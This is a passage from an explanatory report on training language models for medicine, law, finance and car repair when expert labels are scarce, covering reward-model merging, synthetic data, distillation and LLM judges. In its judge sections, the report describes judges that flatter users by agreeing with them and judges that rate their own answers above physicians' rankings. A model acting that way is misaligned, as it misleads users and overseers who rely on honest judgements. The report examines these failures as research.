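| Legal advice, English to Korean | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
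| Legal advice, formal to messy writing | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full set | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL nearly matched target labels on legal advice, but the questions came from Reddit and translation didn't change their subject. The safety result would appeal to anyone with ten expert labels and many unlabelled answers, though accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 depending on which ten examples the model saw. On essays, where the task itself changed, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap to target labels. A simpler method that added imitation of the preferred answers did slightly better on this measure, at 0.562.

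DIAL can also match the wrong things, as Wu and Choudhury acknowledge. Suppose the source task is to find the vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find the fruit among vegetables. The model could learn to choose whatever isn't fruit, and match fruits with fruits and vegetables with vegetables across the two tasks. The embeddings would match, but the model would pick a vegetable in every target question. Something similar could happen with answer B to the patient on warfarin if DIAL matched its tidy, practical advice with the well-liked answers on a general forum.

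### Merging a general reward model with a specialist

A general reward model may choose B simply because it doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. A medical language model may know this but have no training in comparing answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, combine two such models by averaging their parameters, which works only if both began as the same pretrained model:

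merged parameters = λ × specialist model + (1 − λ) × general reward model

They set λ to 0.35 in their main experiments and kept the part of the reward model that outputs the score. The general reward model was trained on UltraFeedback. The merge needs no further training.

Accuracy in choosing between mathematical answers rose from 68.2% to 79.6% after merging with one mathematical model, and to 85.2% after merging with another. When the merged models picked the best of 16 answers to school mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 35.3% to about 41%. Merging with a programming model raised accuracy on programming pairs from 78.9% to 84.3%, but did not help the merged model pick better programs.

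It is less clear that specialist knowledge caused the gains, because one of the mathematical models raised accuracy on the same programming pairs to 85.7%, more than the programming model did. Choosing λ also requires a small set of labelled pairs from the target field, so merging reduces the need for experts but does not remove it. Mathematics is a favourable case for the method because an answer is usually right or wrong, and Lin and colleagues did not test medicine, finance or law. They also did not use a merged reward model to train a language model.

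Merging has reached medicine and finance in another form. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) merges a specialist with a general assistant that has already had safety training. The method works out how each model's parameters differ from those of their shared base model, then adds both sets of changes to the base:

merged model = base + (specialist − base) + (assistant − base)

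With models based on Llama-3-8B, the merged versions scored about as well as the assistant on general safety tests and lost little of their medical or financial knowledge. The researchers also tried training the specialists on general preference pairs with ORPO. This made the medical model about 15% safer but didn't improve the financial model's safety, and it reduced performance in the specialist fields. The comparison may be unfair to ORPO, since the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters to save computing power.

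The same merge made a model specialised for mathematics less safe and worse at mathematics. The researchers suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in parameters, so a merge that worked in finance may not work elsewhere. They also left field-specific safety tests for later work, and a general safety test may not include cases such as a patient who wants ibuprofen for a headache.

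*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found no published study of merging for legal models, but suggests that the method could suit lawyers because it can work without access to confidential files.

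## Can a model write the missing instructions and answers?

A developer who can't pay experts to write instruction data can have a stronger model write it. This is common practice, and most of the financial dataset described earlier is synthetic. Some of the answers will be wrong, and in a specialised field it often takes an expert to spot them.

### Requests from seeds, requests from documents

Self-Instruct, a 2023 method, starts with a small set of requests that people wrote. The developer shows some of them to a model and asks it for new requests with answers. These join the pool, and the cycle repeats until the pool is large enough. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes Unnatural Instructions, a dataset made in a similar way with very little human labour. Models trained on it did about as well as models trained on carefully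 prepared human data, though the tests covered general tasks.

A model that works from seeds tends to write questions about familiar topics. Given the patient's question about warfarin and ibuprofen, it might write fifty more about common painkillers and none about a rarely prescribed drug. Van Duijn and colleagues also warn that synthetic examples tend to lack variety and repeat the model's errors, even when people wrote the seeds.

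Later methods therefore start from documents. For example, a developer could give the teacher model a passage on drug interactions from a prescribing guide and ask for a question that the passage answers. The teacher then writes an answer from the passage, and a person or another model can check that answer against the passage.

Back-translation starts from the answer instead. Suppose a hospital pharmacist has already written a leaflet on painkillers for people who take warfarin. The leaflet becomes the answer, and the model writes a message that a patient might have sent to receive it. The medical content comes from the pharmacist, so the model has much less to invent. MathGenie, a mathematical version from 2024, makes variations on worked solutions and then writes a new problem to fit each one. The drawback is that the pharmacist didn't write the leaflet as a reply to one patient, so it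 may cover many things the patient didn't ask about.

### Writing answers and keeping the good ones

Where no expert text exists, the teacher model also has to write the answer, as in ordinary distillation. This became harder with models that reason at length before answering, because commercial services stopped returning the full reasoning. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, developers now use open models as teachers more often, since anyone who runs the model can see everything it writes.

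The developer can also sample several answers to each request and keep those that pass a check. If each answer has a 30% chance of passing, eight attempts give about a 94% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.7⁸). The check might be a rule, an LLM judge, or agreement among the samples. This method works best where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics and programming. In law, a program can confirm that a cited case exists, but whether the case supports the argument is harder to check automatically.

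Some medical tasks are nearly as easy to check. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) cites Vedula and colleagues (2025), who used large models to teach small ones to extract clinical information from medical notes. If a large model lists warfarin among a patient's drugs, anyone can search the note for the word. Advice about taking ibuprofen is harder to verify because the note doesn't contain the answer.

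### How Hitachi made its car-repair data

Kumar and colleagues combined several of these methods to build DiagnosticSLM, the Hitachi model. They began with internal documents and technical manuals, from which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters extracted phrases such as "Replace valve stem seals". An expert checked the phrases, and web searches for them found 706,971 pages.

Many of the pages had little to do with cars. The Llama model labelled 20,000 of them as relevant or irrelevant, and people who reviewed a sample for two hours made no corrections. A small classifier learned from these labels and sorted the rest. Its 88.2% accuracy measures agreement with Llama's labels rather than with a mechanic's judgement. Comparing the texts with eight topic descriptions and removing duplicates left 387,572 texts, with about 257 million tokens.

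Kumar and colleagues then had Google's Gemma-2-27B rewrite the texts, instructing it to delete anything unrelated to cars and add accurate detail from its own knowledge. The rewriting took about 5,400 GPU-hours, some 46 times as long as the further pretraining that followed. The final collection had 206 million tokens. They don't report results for a model trained on the original pages, so it's unclear whether the rewriting was worth the compute.

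GPT-4o wrote the instruction data. For each example, the program picked one of eight topics, such as brakes, and one of ten tasks, such as summarising or multiple-choice questions, and showed GPT-4o three examples of the task. Automatic checks rejected anything off topic, too long or short, badly formatted, or too close to another example or a test question. The researchers also mixed in Alpaca, a general collection that was likewise produced by distillation.

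They measured the effect on their 876 multiple-choice questions by training versions of the model with and without each ingredient:

| Further pretraining on car texts | Instruction data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | Alpaca | 30.71% |
| Yes | Alpaca | 37.79% |
| No | Alpaca and car examples | 38.24% |
| Yes | Alpaca and car examples | 44.41% |

The car examples added about 7 points with or without the further pretraining, which itself added 6 or 7.

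Part of this gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, which were among the tasks that GPT-4o wrote for the model. After the further pretraining alone, the model answered C to 868 of the 876 questions and scored 23.52%, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers reworded the questions so that models had to write out an answer, the finished model's score fell from 45.32% to 38.31%. That was still well above the 22.08% scored by the general Llama model of the same size, but only 2 points above Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The finished model got 65 of 117 right on a sentence-completion test, compared with 60 for Phi-4-mini, but Phi-4-mini wrote better summaries.

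A general 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.92% on the multiple-choice test without any of this training. The whole pipeline therefore brought a 3-billion-parameter model roughly level with a general model more than twice its size. This is useful to a company that wants to run a small model on its own machines, but the model is still far less reliable than a good mechanic.

### How wrong facts get in

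Kumar and colleagues instructed Gemma to use its automotive knowledge to make sure its additions were correct, and they acknowledge assuming that it had this knowledge. As evidence that the rewriting improved the texts, they report that about two thirds moved closer to the topic descriptions. This measures whether a text is about a topic such as brakes, but not whether its content is correct. The checks on GPT-4o's examples don't test correctness either, so an answer with the wrong tightening torque for a wheel bolt would pass them all if it was on topic and in the right format.

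Adding a second model to check the facts helps only to a limited extent, because models learn from much the same text and can share mistakes. Suppose that 2,000 of 20,000 answers are wrong, and the checking model catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise them all, 400 remain. If it shares the teacher's mistake in half of them, 1,200 remain, and repeating the check cannot bring the number below 1,000.

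The teacher's confidence is also a poor guide to correctness. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried using a teacher's probabilities to choose among reworded mathematics problems. The versions the teacher rated as more probable tended to lead to fewer correct answers, with a correlation of −0.41.

Grounding the answer in a document is a better but imperfect remedy. Yang and colleagues gave a small model full worked solutions to 116 mathematics problems that it could not solve reliably, and its accuracy rose by 26.9 points. On the 57 problems that it had never solved, however, its accuracy was only 17.5% even with the solutions. A teacher model given a prescribing guide may likewise use it incorrectly, particularly in difficult cases.

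If a strict program can verify the answers, researchers don't need to trust another model. In the same study, a loose rule for recognising a right answer produced an apparent improvement of 11.7%, which shrank to 0.8% when the researchers required a verified final answer.

Experts can also check a sample. If a physician reads 300 random answers from a set of 20,000 and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. At six minutes an answer and $140 an hour, this takes 30 hours and costs $4,200. But an error rate just under 1% would still leave almost 200 wrong answers, and they might all concern the same drug. A spot check can therefore identify a bad dataset, but it is a poor way to find the last few errors. For a language dataset called WANLI, people filtered and corrected every example, which is more thorough but brings back most of the cost of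 expert labels.

### Tone is easier to copy than knowledge

A student model can have gaps even when the answers it learns from are perfect. Gudibande and colleagues showed this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models to imitate commercial ones. The students picked up the teacher's style and confidence but were less factually accurate. Van Duijn and colleagues add that usually only tests of specific abilities reveal the difference.

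The cause may simply be repetition. All 20,000 answers in a dataset demonstrate the teacher's tone, but perhaps only one mentions a particular drug. The student therefore sees far more examples of how a pharmacist sounds than of what a pharmacist knows about that drug.

Facts that are new to the student cause a further problem. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that unfamiliar finetuning examples control how language models hallucinate, or invent facts. A student trained to reply confidently about drugs it has never read about may be learning to guess, and it could also guess when a patient asks about a drug that was not in the data. Training on wrong answers can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of those answers, as a later section explains.

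More recent results on teaching models new facts are more encouraging, provided that the facts come from many documents. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the company's internal documents, which could not have been in any public model's training data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a standard test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. The company recovered most of this loss with a different kind of distillation.

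### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers learns only from situations that arise in those answers. If the teacher always begins by warning the patient against ibuprofen, the student never learns how to continue after recommending the drug. One early mistake can then lead to others. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher score the student's own answers.

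1. The student writes its own answer to a request.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates how probable it would have found each token at that point.
3. Each token receives a penalty for being more probable to the student than to the teacher.
4. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely, and those with negative penalties more likely.

If y_t is the token at position t, π the student and T the teacher, the penalty is

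log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log T(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose the student is naming a painkiller for the patient on warfarin. It gives "ibuprofen" a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.01. The penalty for writing that word is log(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1. If the student gives "paracetamol" 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the penalty is about −1.3, which is in effect a reward. The average penalty over what the student writes is called the reverse KL divergence, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

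On-policy distillation scores every token, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one score, so the student learns much faster. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen team in which a model trained on a teacher's answers scored 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Large developers have since adopted the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes Nemotron 3 Ultra, an NVIDIA model that learned from more than ten teachers, each specialised in its own field.

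Thinking Machines Lab used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for its internal assistant, and used general chat requests instead of questions about the company.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

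The teacher had never seen the documents, so the student must have learned the facts from the documents themselves, while the teacher restored the habits of a good assistant. A hospital could try the same approach with its treatment protocols, but a model that follows instructions isn't necessarily safe, and the company did not test safety.

On-policy distillation may work worst on the cases where developers most want an expert. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 904 mathematics problems that it often got wrong, with a larger Qwen model as the teacher. They also tried other ways of applying the teacher's guidance. All eight setups in their main comparison lowered accuracy, even though the student became more like the teacher. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the main test had only 30 problems and three runs of one setup gave changes of −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. The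 same program raised a weaker student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 easier problems, so a bug is unlikely to explain the failure.

Yang and colleagues suggest that once the student makes a mistake, the teacher has to judge the rest of the answer as a continuation of it. If the student has told the patient that ibuprofen works well for a headache, "Take it with food" is a natural next sentence for any model, so it gets little or no penalty. The same thing happens in Thinking Machines Lab's own example, where a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the phrases that lead the student astray but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them.

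Giving the teacher the right answer might help. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one model acts as both student and teacher. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher also gets a reference solution to use when marking the student's attempt. In medicine or law, expert-written answers could serve as the references. Reference solutions don't guarantee an improvement, though. Yang and colleagues also trained a student to imitate them, and accuracy fell by 11.7% in a single run.

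### Training on model output again and again

A student's answers can become the next student's training data, either on purpose or because the next developer collects web pages that contain them. Researchers have found that after several such rounds, a model loses the rare parts of what people originally wrote and its text becomes more repetitive. They call this model collapse. It resembles the single template that appeared after one round of pseudo-labels, but it develops more slowly.

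Rare cases can disappear by chance alone when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Suppose three of 10,000 patient questions concern a rare disease. A model learns from them and writes 10,000 new ones, and the next model learns only from those. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its data perfectly, there is a 5% chance that none of the questions concern the disease after one round. The chance grows to about 39% after five rounds and 60% after ten. Once the disease is missing, no later model in the chain can learn about it. Real models lose rare cases faster because they favour common ones.

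If every model trains on the original 10,000 questions as well as the latest synthetic ones, the three real questions stay in the training data, so a disease that drops out of one round can return in the next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe keeping the real data as the standard remedy. They also cite evidence that training repeatedly on synthetic data alone brings diminishing gains and eventually does harm, and that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile.

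A hospital that trains one student on one teacher's answers has taken only the first step in this chain, so full collapse is not its main worry. But performance still drops first on rare cases, and small students are already weak on rarely mentioned facts. A hospital with fifty real questions about a rare disease should keep them in the training data however many synthetic ones it adds.

### Permission to train on the answers

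A developer who uses a commercial teacher model must also comply with the provider's terms. Most providers forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, according to van Duijn and colleagues. OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also prohibit extracting output automatically, which is how developers normally build a dataset.

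Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API have a separate agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, refer to that agreement and add no rule about training on outputs. One version of OpenAI's Services Agreement bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, "except for a Permitted Exception". The exceptions in OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) were narrow. Customers could train models that classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute or sell the models. That might cover a program that sorts incoming messages by urgency, but not one that answers them.

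Much depends on what counts as competing. A car-repair model like Hitachi's does not obviously compete with any product listed in the Service terms. The case is less clear for a medical or financial assistant, because the list includes ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Financial Services. A hospital that wants to train its own assistant on GPT answers would be wise to ask OpenAI first, even if only its own staff will use the assistant. Using an open model as the teacher avoids OpenAI's terms, but that model's licence may set its own conditions.

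## Can a model judge answers in place of an expert?

A developer who has plenty of answers but no pharmacist to compare them can ask a language model to choose the better ones. The model can judge each comparison separately, whereas Karouzos and colleagues used a fixed rule under which the teacher's answer always won. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and often use that name even when the training step is DPO, which involves no reinforcement learning.

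### How a judge's choices become training data

1. The developer collects requests, such as the patient's question about warfarin and ibuprofen.
2. The model in training writes two or more answers to each request, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. An LLM judge reads the request and two answers, along with instructions on what makes an answer good, and picks one.
4. The judge sees the same pair again in the opposite order.
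5. The developer combines the two verdicts into a pseudo-label, or drops the pair if they conflict.
6. The pairs train a reward model or go straight into DPO, as a pharmacist's choices would.

The fourth step is there because judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to compare its own answers with those of a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. By changing only the order of the answers, they could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions.

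Suppose a judge would choose answer A 75% of the time if order had no effect, which means log-odds of 1.1. Suppose also that coming first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds and coming second subtracts 1. The judge then chooses A 89% of the time when A comes first and 52% when it comes second. Averaging the two log-odds, 2.1 and 0.1, recovers the original 1.1. If the judge returns only a verdict, the developer can keep just the pairs on which the verdicts from both orders agree, but this discards many close pairs, where expert judgement would be most useful.

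Swapping the order of the answers corrects only for position bias. If the judge rates answer B higher because its advice about food and dosage is tidy, B will win in both orders.

### Where the method came from

Anthropic introduced this kind of training in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of written principles, then learned from the rewrites. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices were used to train a reward model. The AI feedback covered harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness.

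Google researchers later compared AI and human feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). People preferred summaries of general text from either method to those from SFT alone about 70% of the time. AI feedback has since become so common that some developers may use it without noticing. For example, UltraFeedback, the general preference set used for Hitachi's car-repair model and DogeRM, contains ratings by GPT-4.

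*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) removed the separate judge. A Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each request, marked them out of five, trained with DPO on its best and worst, and repeated the process. Between the first and third versions, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, with another GPT-4 model as the judge, and its answers more than doubled in length. The method is limited in specialised fields, because a model that hasn't learned that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin can't mark down its own answers for recommending the combination.

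### Dietitians and psychologists

Model judges do well on general chat. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons between chatbots.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with experts. They wrote 25 requests in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers in their own field. GPT-4 and ten members of the public per field also chose between the answers.

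| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with the public | 80% | 80% |

The last row is the most worrying for a developer who wants to replace an expert. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with the public because its training relied mostly on non-experts' preferences. Such a judge could well pick answer B for the patient on warfarin.

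The written explanations support this reading. One psychologist called an answer "harmful, bad" because it told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such harms. It also tended to treat detail as clarity, whereas the psychologists worried that too much information could confuse or alarm a client.

The study is small, however. With 25 requests per field, the 4-point gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert amounts to about one request. The same instruction cut agreement from 70% to 40% on which mental health answer was clearer, but each percentage is based on only about ten questions.

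### How much agreement is enough?

A judge can't agree with every expert when the experts disagree, so an agreement rate of 64% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with each other. A judge can also exceed the experts' rate. If 75% of pharmacists would choose A and the rest B, two pharmacists picked at random agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but a judge that always chooses A agrees with a random pharmacist 75% of the time.

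If two experts agree on 75% of pairs, the best possible judge would match a single expert on between 75% and 85% of them. The lower figure applies if experts are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the higher one if they split in the same proportion on every pair. GPT-4's 64% in dietetics is well below this range.

How often a model judge agrees with experts also depends on how expert opinion is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51% of the time.

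Some agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In another study in the same review, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of 0.59, because the judge and the experts would have agreed about half the time by chance.

### Finance, law and biomedicine

Most evidence from outside healthcare concerns labelling texts, which is simpler than choosing between answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models the written guidelines that human experts had used to label texts. They counted how often each model gave the experts' label on 200 items from each of five datasets. The table shows the best result from the four ordinary models with a plain prompt, and the best from the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at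 length before answering.

| Task | Possible labels | Best ordinary model | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: how two named entities are related | 22 | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| Finance: whether a statement points to tighter or easier monetary policy | 3 | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Law: type of contract clause | 32 | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| Law: purpose of a passage in a court decision | 7 | 47.0% | 46.5% |
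| Biomedicine: purpose of a passage in a research abstract | 5 | 79.5% | 84.5% |

The ordinary models averaged 64% to 69% across the five tasks. Asking them to think step by step lowered all four averages, by 0.4 to 1.7 points. No single model exceeded 50% on the court decisions with any method, though the same models recognised contract clauses well. A developer therefore can't assume that a model able to judge one legal task will be able to judge another.

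Tseng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models offer no substantial advantage. Only two of their 20 statistical comparisons favoured a reasoning model, and one would be expected by chance. But 200 items are too few to reliably detect a gain of three or four points, and the two reasoning models did average about 72% and 73%. All six models are also much less capable than those now available.

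The researchers then had three models discuss their labels for up to two rounds. Accuracy rose, and the models disagreed on fewer than 10 items by the end. They still agreed on many wrong labels, so unanimity among models is weak evidence that a label is right. One reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its first label, even when another model had the right one.

### A more favourable picture in healthcare

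Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges and found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings. Across 13 studies, judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In ten studies that reported kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. In another 13, the correlation between judges' and experts' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94.

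The task explains much of this spread.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions based on guidelines | 96% |
| Adequacy and safety of advice on lung cancer care | 90% |
| Facts in summaries of hospital stays | 89% |
| Mental health counselling | 73% |
| Fine distinctions between biomedical terms | 66% |

Model judges do best when the instructions are specific and the answer is in the text they are given. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed narrow tasks such as extracting the diagnoses from a reply, and one experienced clinician found at least 95% of what it reported to be correct. That accuracy may not carry over to choosing the better of two sensible treatment plans.

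The review's figures may overstate how well model judges agree with experts. They come from at most 36 of the 134 studies, though others may have checked their judges with different measures. Researchers are also more likely to publish an agreement rate if it supports their method. And a judge that does well on ordinary cases may do much worse when those cases are changed. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts.

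### Do current models judge better?

Two studies from 2026 tested much newer models, with mixed results. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 with physicians' scores on five clinical tasks.

| Task | Physicians with one another | Best of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
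| Reasoning in teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Published case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best model matched physicians on three tasks, but a developer without physicians' scores wouldn't know which model to pick. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. No model was consistently strict. Claude, for example, was the harshest of the three on the case conferences but more lenient than physicians on the emergency cases. Buckley and colleagues brought a smaller model close to the physicians by training it on the physicians' scores, a use of expert labels that a later section covers.

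*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides a test closer to preference training. The study used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The last three also judged the same pairs.

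The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but differed on the rest of the ranking. The researchers measured agreement across the whole ranking with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. It averaged 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. The physicians ranked four systems on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and usefulness, which makes 30 pairs. The averages would correspond to Gemini ordering 22 of the 30 pairs as the physicians did, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 only 12.

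These are small numbers, and the physicians often disagreed with one another. They agreed on 74% to 77% of comparisons, but their kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on how easily a reader could verify the answer. OpenEvidence, whose product won, also supplied the questions and sent out the survey, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. These connections are a good reason to be cautious about the product's win, but it is less clear how they would explain GPT-5.5's poor performance as a judge.

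### Why the kind of error matters

Two judges with the same accuracy can affect training very differently. Suppose one of them reverses 20% of its choices at random. If 75% of pharmacists prefer answer A, this judge will choose A 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). A reward model trained on enough of its choices still ranks A above B, but with a smaller difference in reward. The developer can make up for the noise with roughly 2.8 times as many pairs, since the number needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate.

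Suppose the other judge is right about everything except drug interactions, which matter in 20% of the pairs, and always chooses the more dangerous answer there. It is also right 80% of the time, but collecting more pairs only makes the reward model score the dangerous answers higher more consistently. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse by training the language model to write more answers like these. An agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two judges, so someone has to look at which cases they get wrong.

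*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) found seemingly systematic differences between the ratings of simulated and real physicians. Seven models each simulated 137 physicians rating how likely they were to raise services such as screening or exercise advice with two patients. The real ratings came from 137 physicians surveyed in 2017.

The models' overall rankings were similar to the physicians', with an average correlation of 0.83. The models matched physicians 94% of the time on services where physicians largely agreed, but only 21% of the time where physicians were divided. On short visits, the models gave high priority to disputed lifestyle advice 8.8% of the time, compared with 38% for physicians. The models' ratings also varied much less than the physicians' did. A developer who used such models in place of a panel of physicians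 would overestimate how much physicians agree, and would probably train the final model to neglect advice on diet and exercise.

The models were role-playing physicians, not judging answers. In three of the four scenarios, four of the seven models chose services with a higher expected gain in years of life per choice than the physicians did. A model that disagrees with experts is therefore not always wrong, but checking whether it is requires evidence about patients' outcomes.

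### Length, flattery and familiar writing

A preference for long answers is one of the best-known systematic errors of model judges. Dubois and colleagues (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024) estimated how much of a model's win rate came from length and removed that part statistically. The judge's ranking of models then correlated more closely with a ranking based on human votes (0.98, up from 0.94). Specific instructions may also help. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites a study in which GPT-4-Turbo scored answers against criteria written for each request and showed no sign of favouring longer answers.

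Physicians may also favour longer answers. In the study by Feng and colleagues, every system did better on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer of the two. Some of that advantage may be fair, since a longer answer can contain a warning that a shorter one leaves out. Removing all the effect of length could therefore also remove credit for useful medical content.

Judges can also reward answers that agree with the user. Suppose the patient adds, "My sister takes ibuprofen with warfarin and she's fine, so I assume it's safe." A reply that confirms this would be pleasant to read, but following it would be dangerous. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Telling the reward model to look for truthful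 answers reduced the problem. A developer can also remove the patient's opinion from the judge's copy of the request, provided the opinion contains no medical facts.

The evidence that judges favour their own writing is less consistent. Physicians ranked GPT-5.5's answers last on all five qualities, but Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rated them much higher, especially for accuracy and usefulness. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in the three models they tested. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, and not only to which model wrote it. If so, hiding the author's name won't remove the preference.

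Using a judge from another developer is a more promising remedy, particularly for factual errors. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) points out that models from the same family tend to miss the same factual errors. Of the 49 studies it reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges.

Developers can also combine judges from several families. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small models matched human ratings better than one large model did. In newer medical results, however, panels did worse than the best single judge. A panel of the three models tested by Buckley and colleagues agreed with physicians on 44% of the landmark cases, compared with 68% for Gemini alone. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the panel's tau was −0.067, worse than Gemini's or Claude's. Averaging helps when judges make different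 mistakes, but if most of them make the same mistake, the panel can be wrong even when one judge is right.

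## Can written professional standards replace pairwise labels?

The answer a clinician prefers isn't necessarily the safer one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) studied 26,804 comparisons from MOOVE, a website where clinicians choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for answers that could mislead or harm. At least 736 clinicians took part, giving over 376,000 ratings to answers from 13 models.

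For 5,168 comparisons, the study could check each clinician's choice against the same clinician's ratings of both answers.

| Chosen answer's rating, compared with the rejected one | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Clinicians seldom chose the answer they considered more harmful. Ties were much more common, and in 19.8% of comparisons the chosen answer had no advantage in harmlessness, accuracy, clinical reasoning or handling of uncertainty. A clinician with two equally safe answers has to decide on some other basis, so these choices aren't mistakes. But the two answers may be equally dangerous, and a preference pair can't record that.

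Across the 12 models with results in the paper, preference and harmlessness failure rate have almost no correlation (about −0.06). The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of its ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, second from last in preference, received one in only 6.8%. This is weak evidence because the models answered different cases, and some had to interpret heart tracings, a task that models nearly always did badly.

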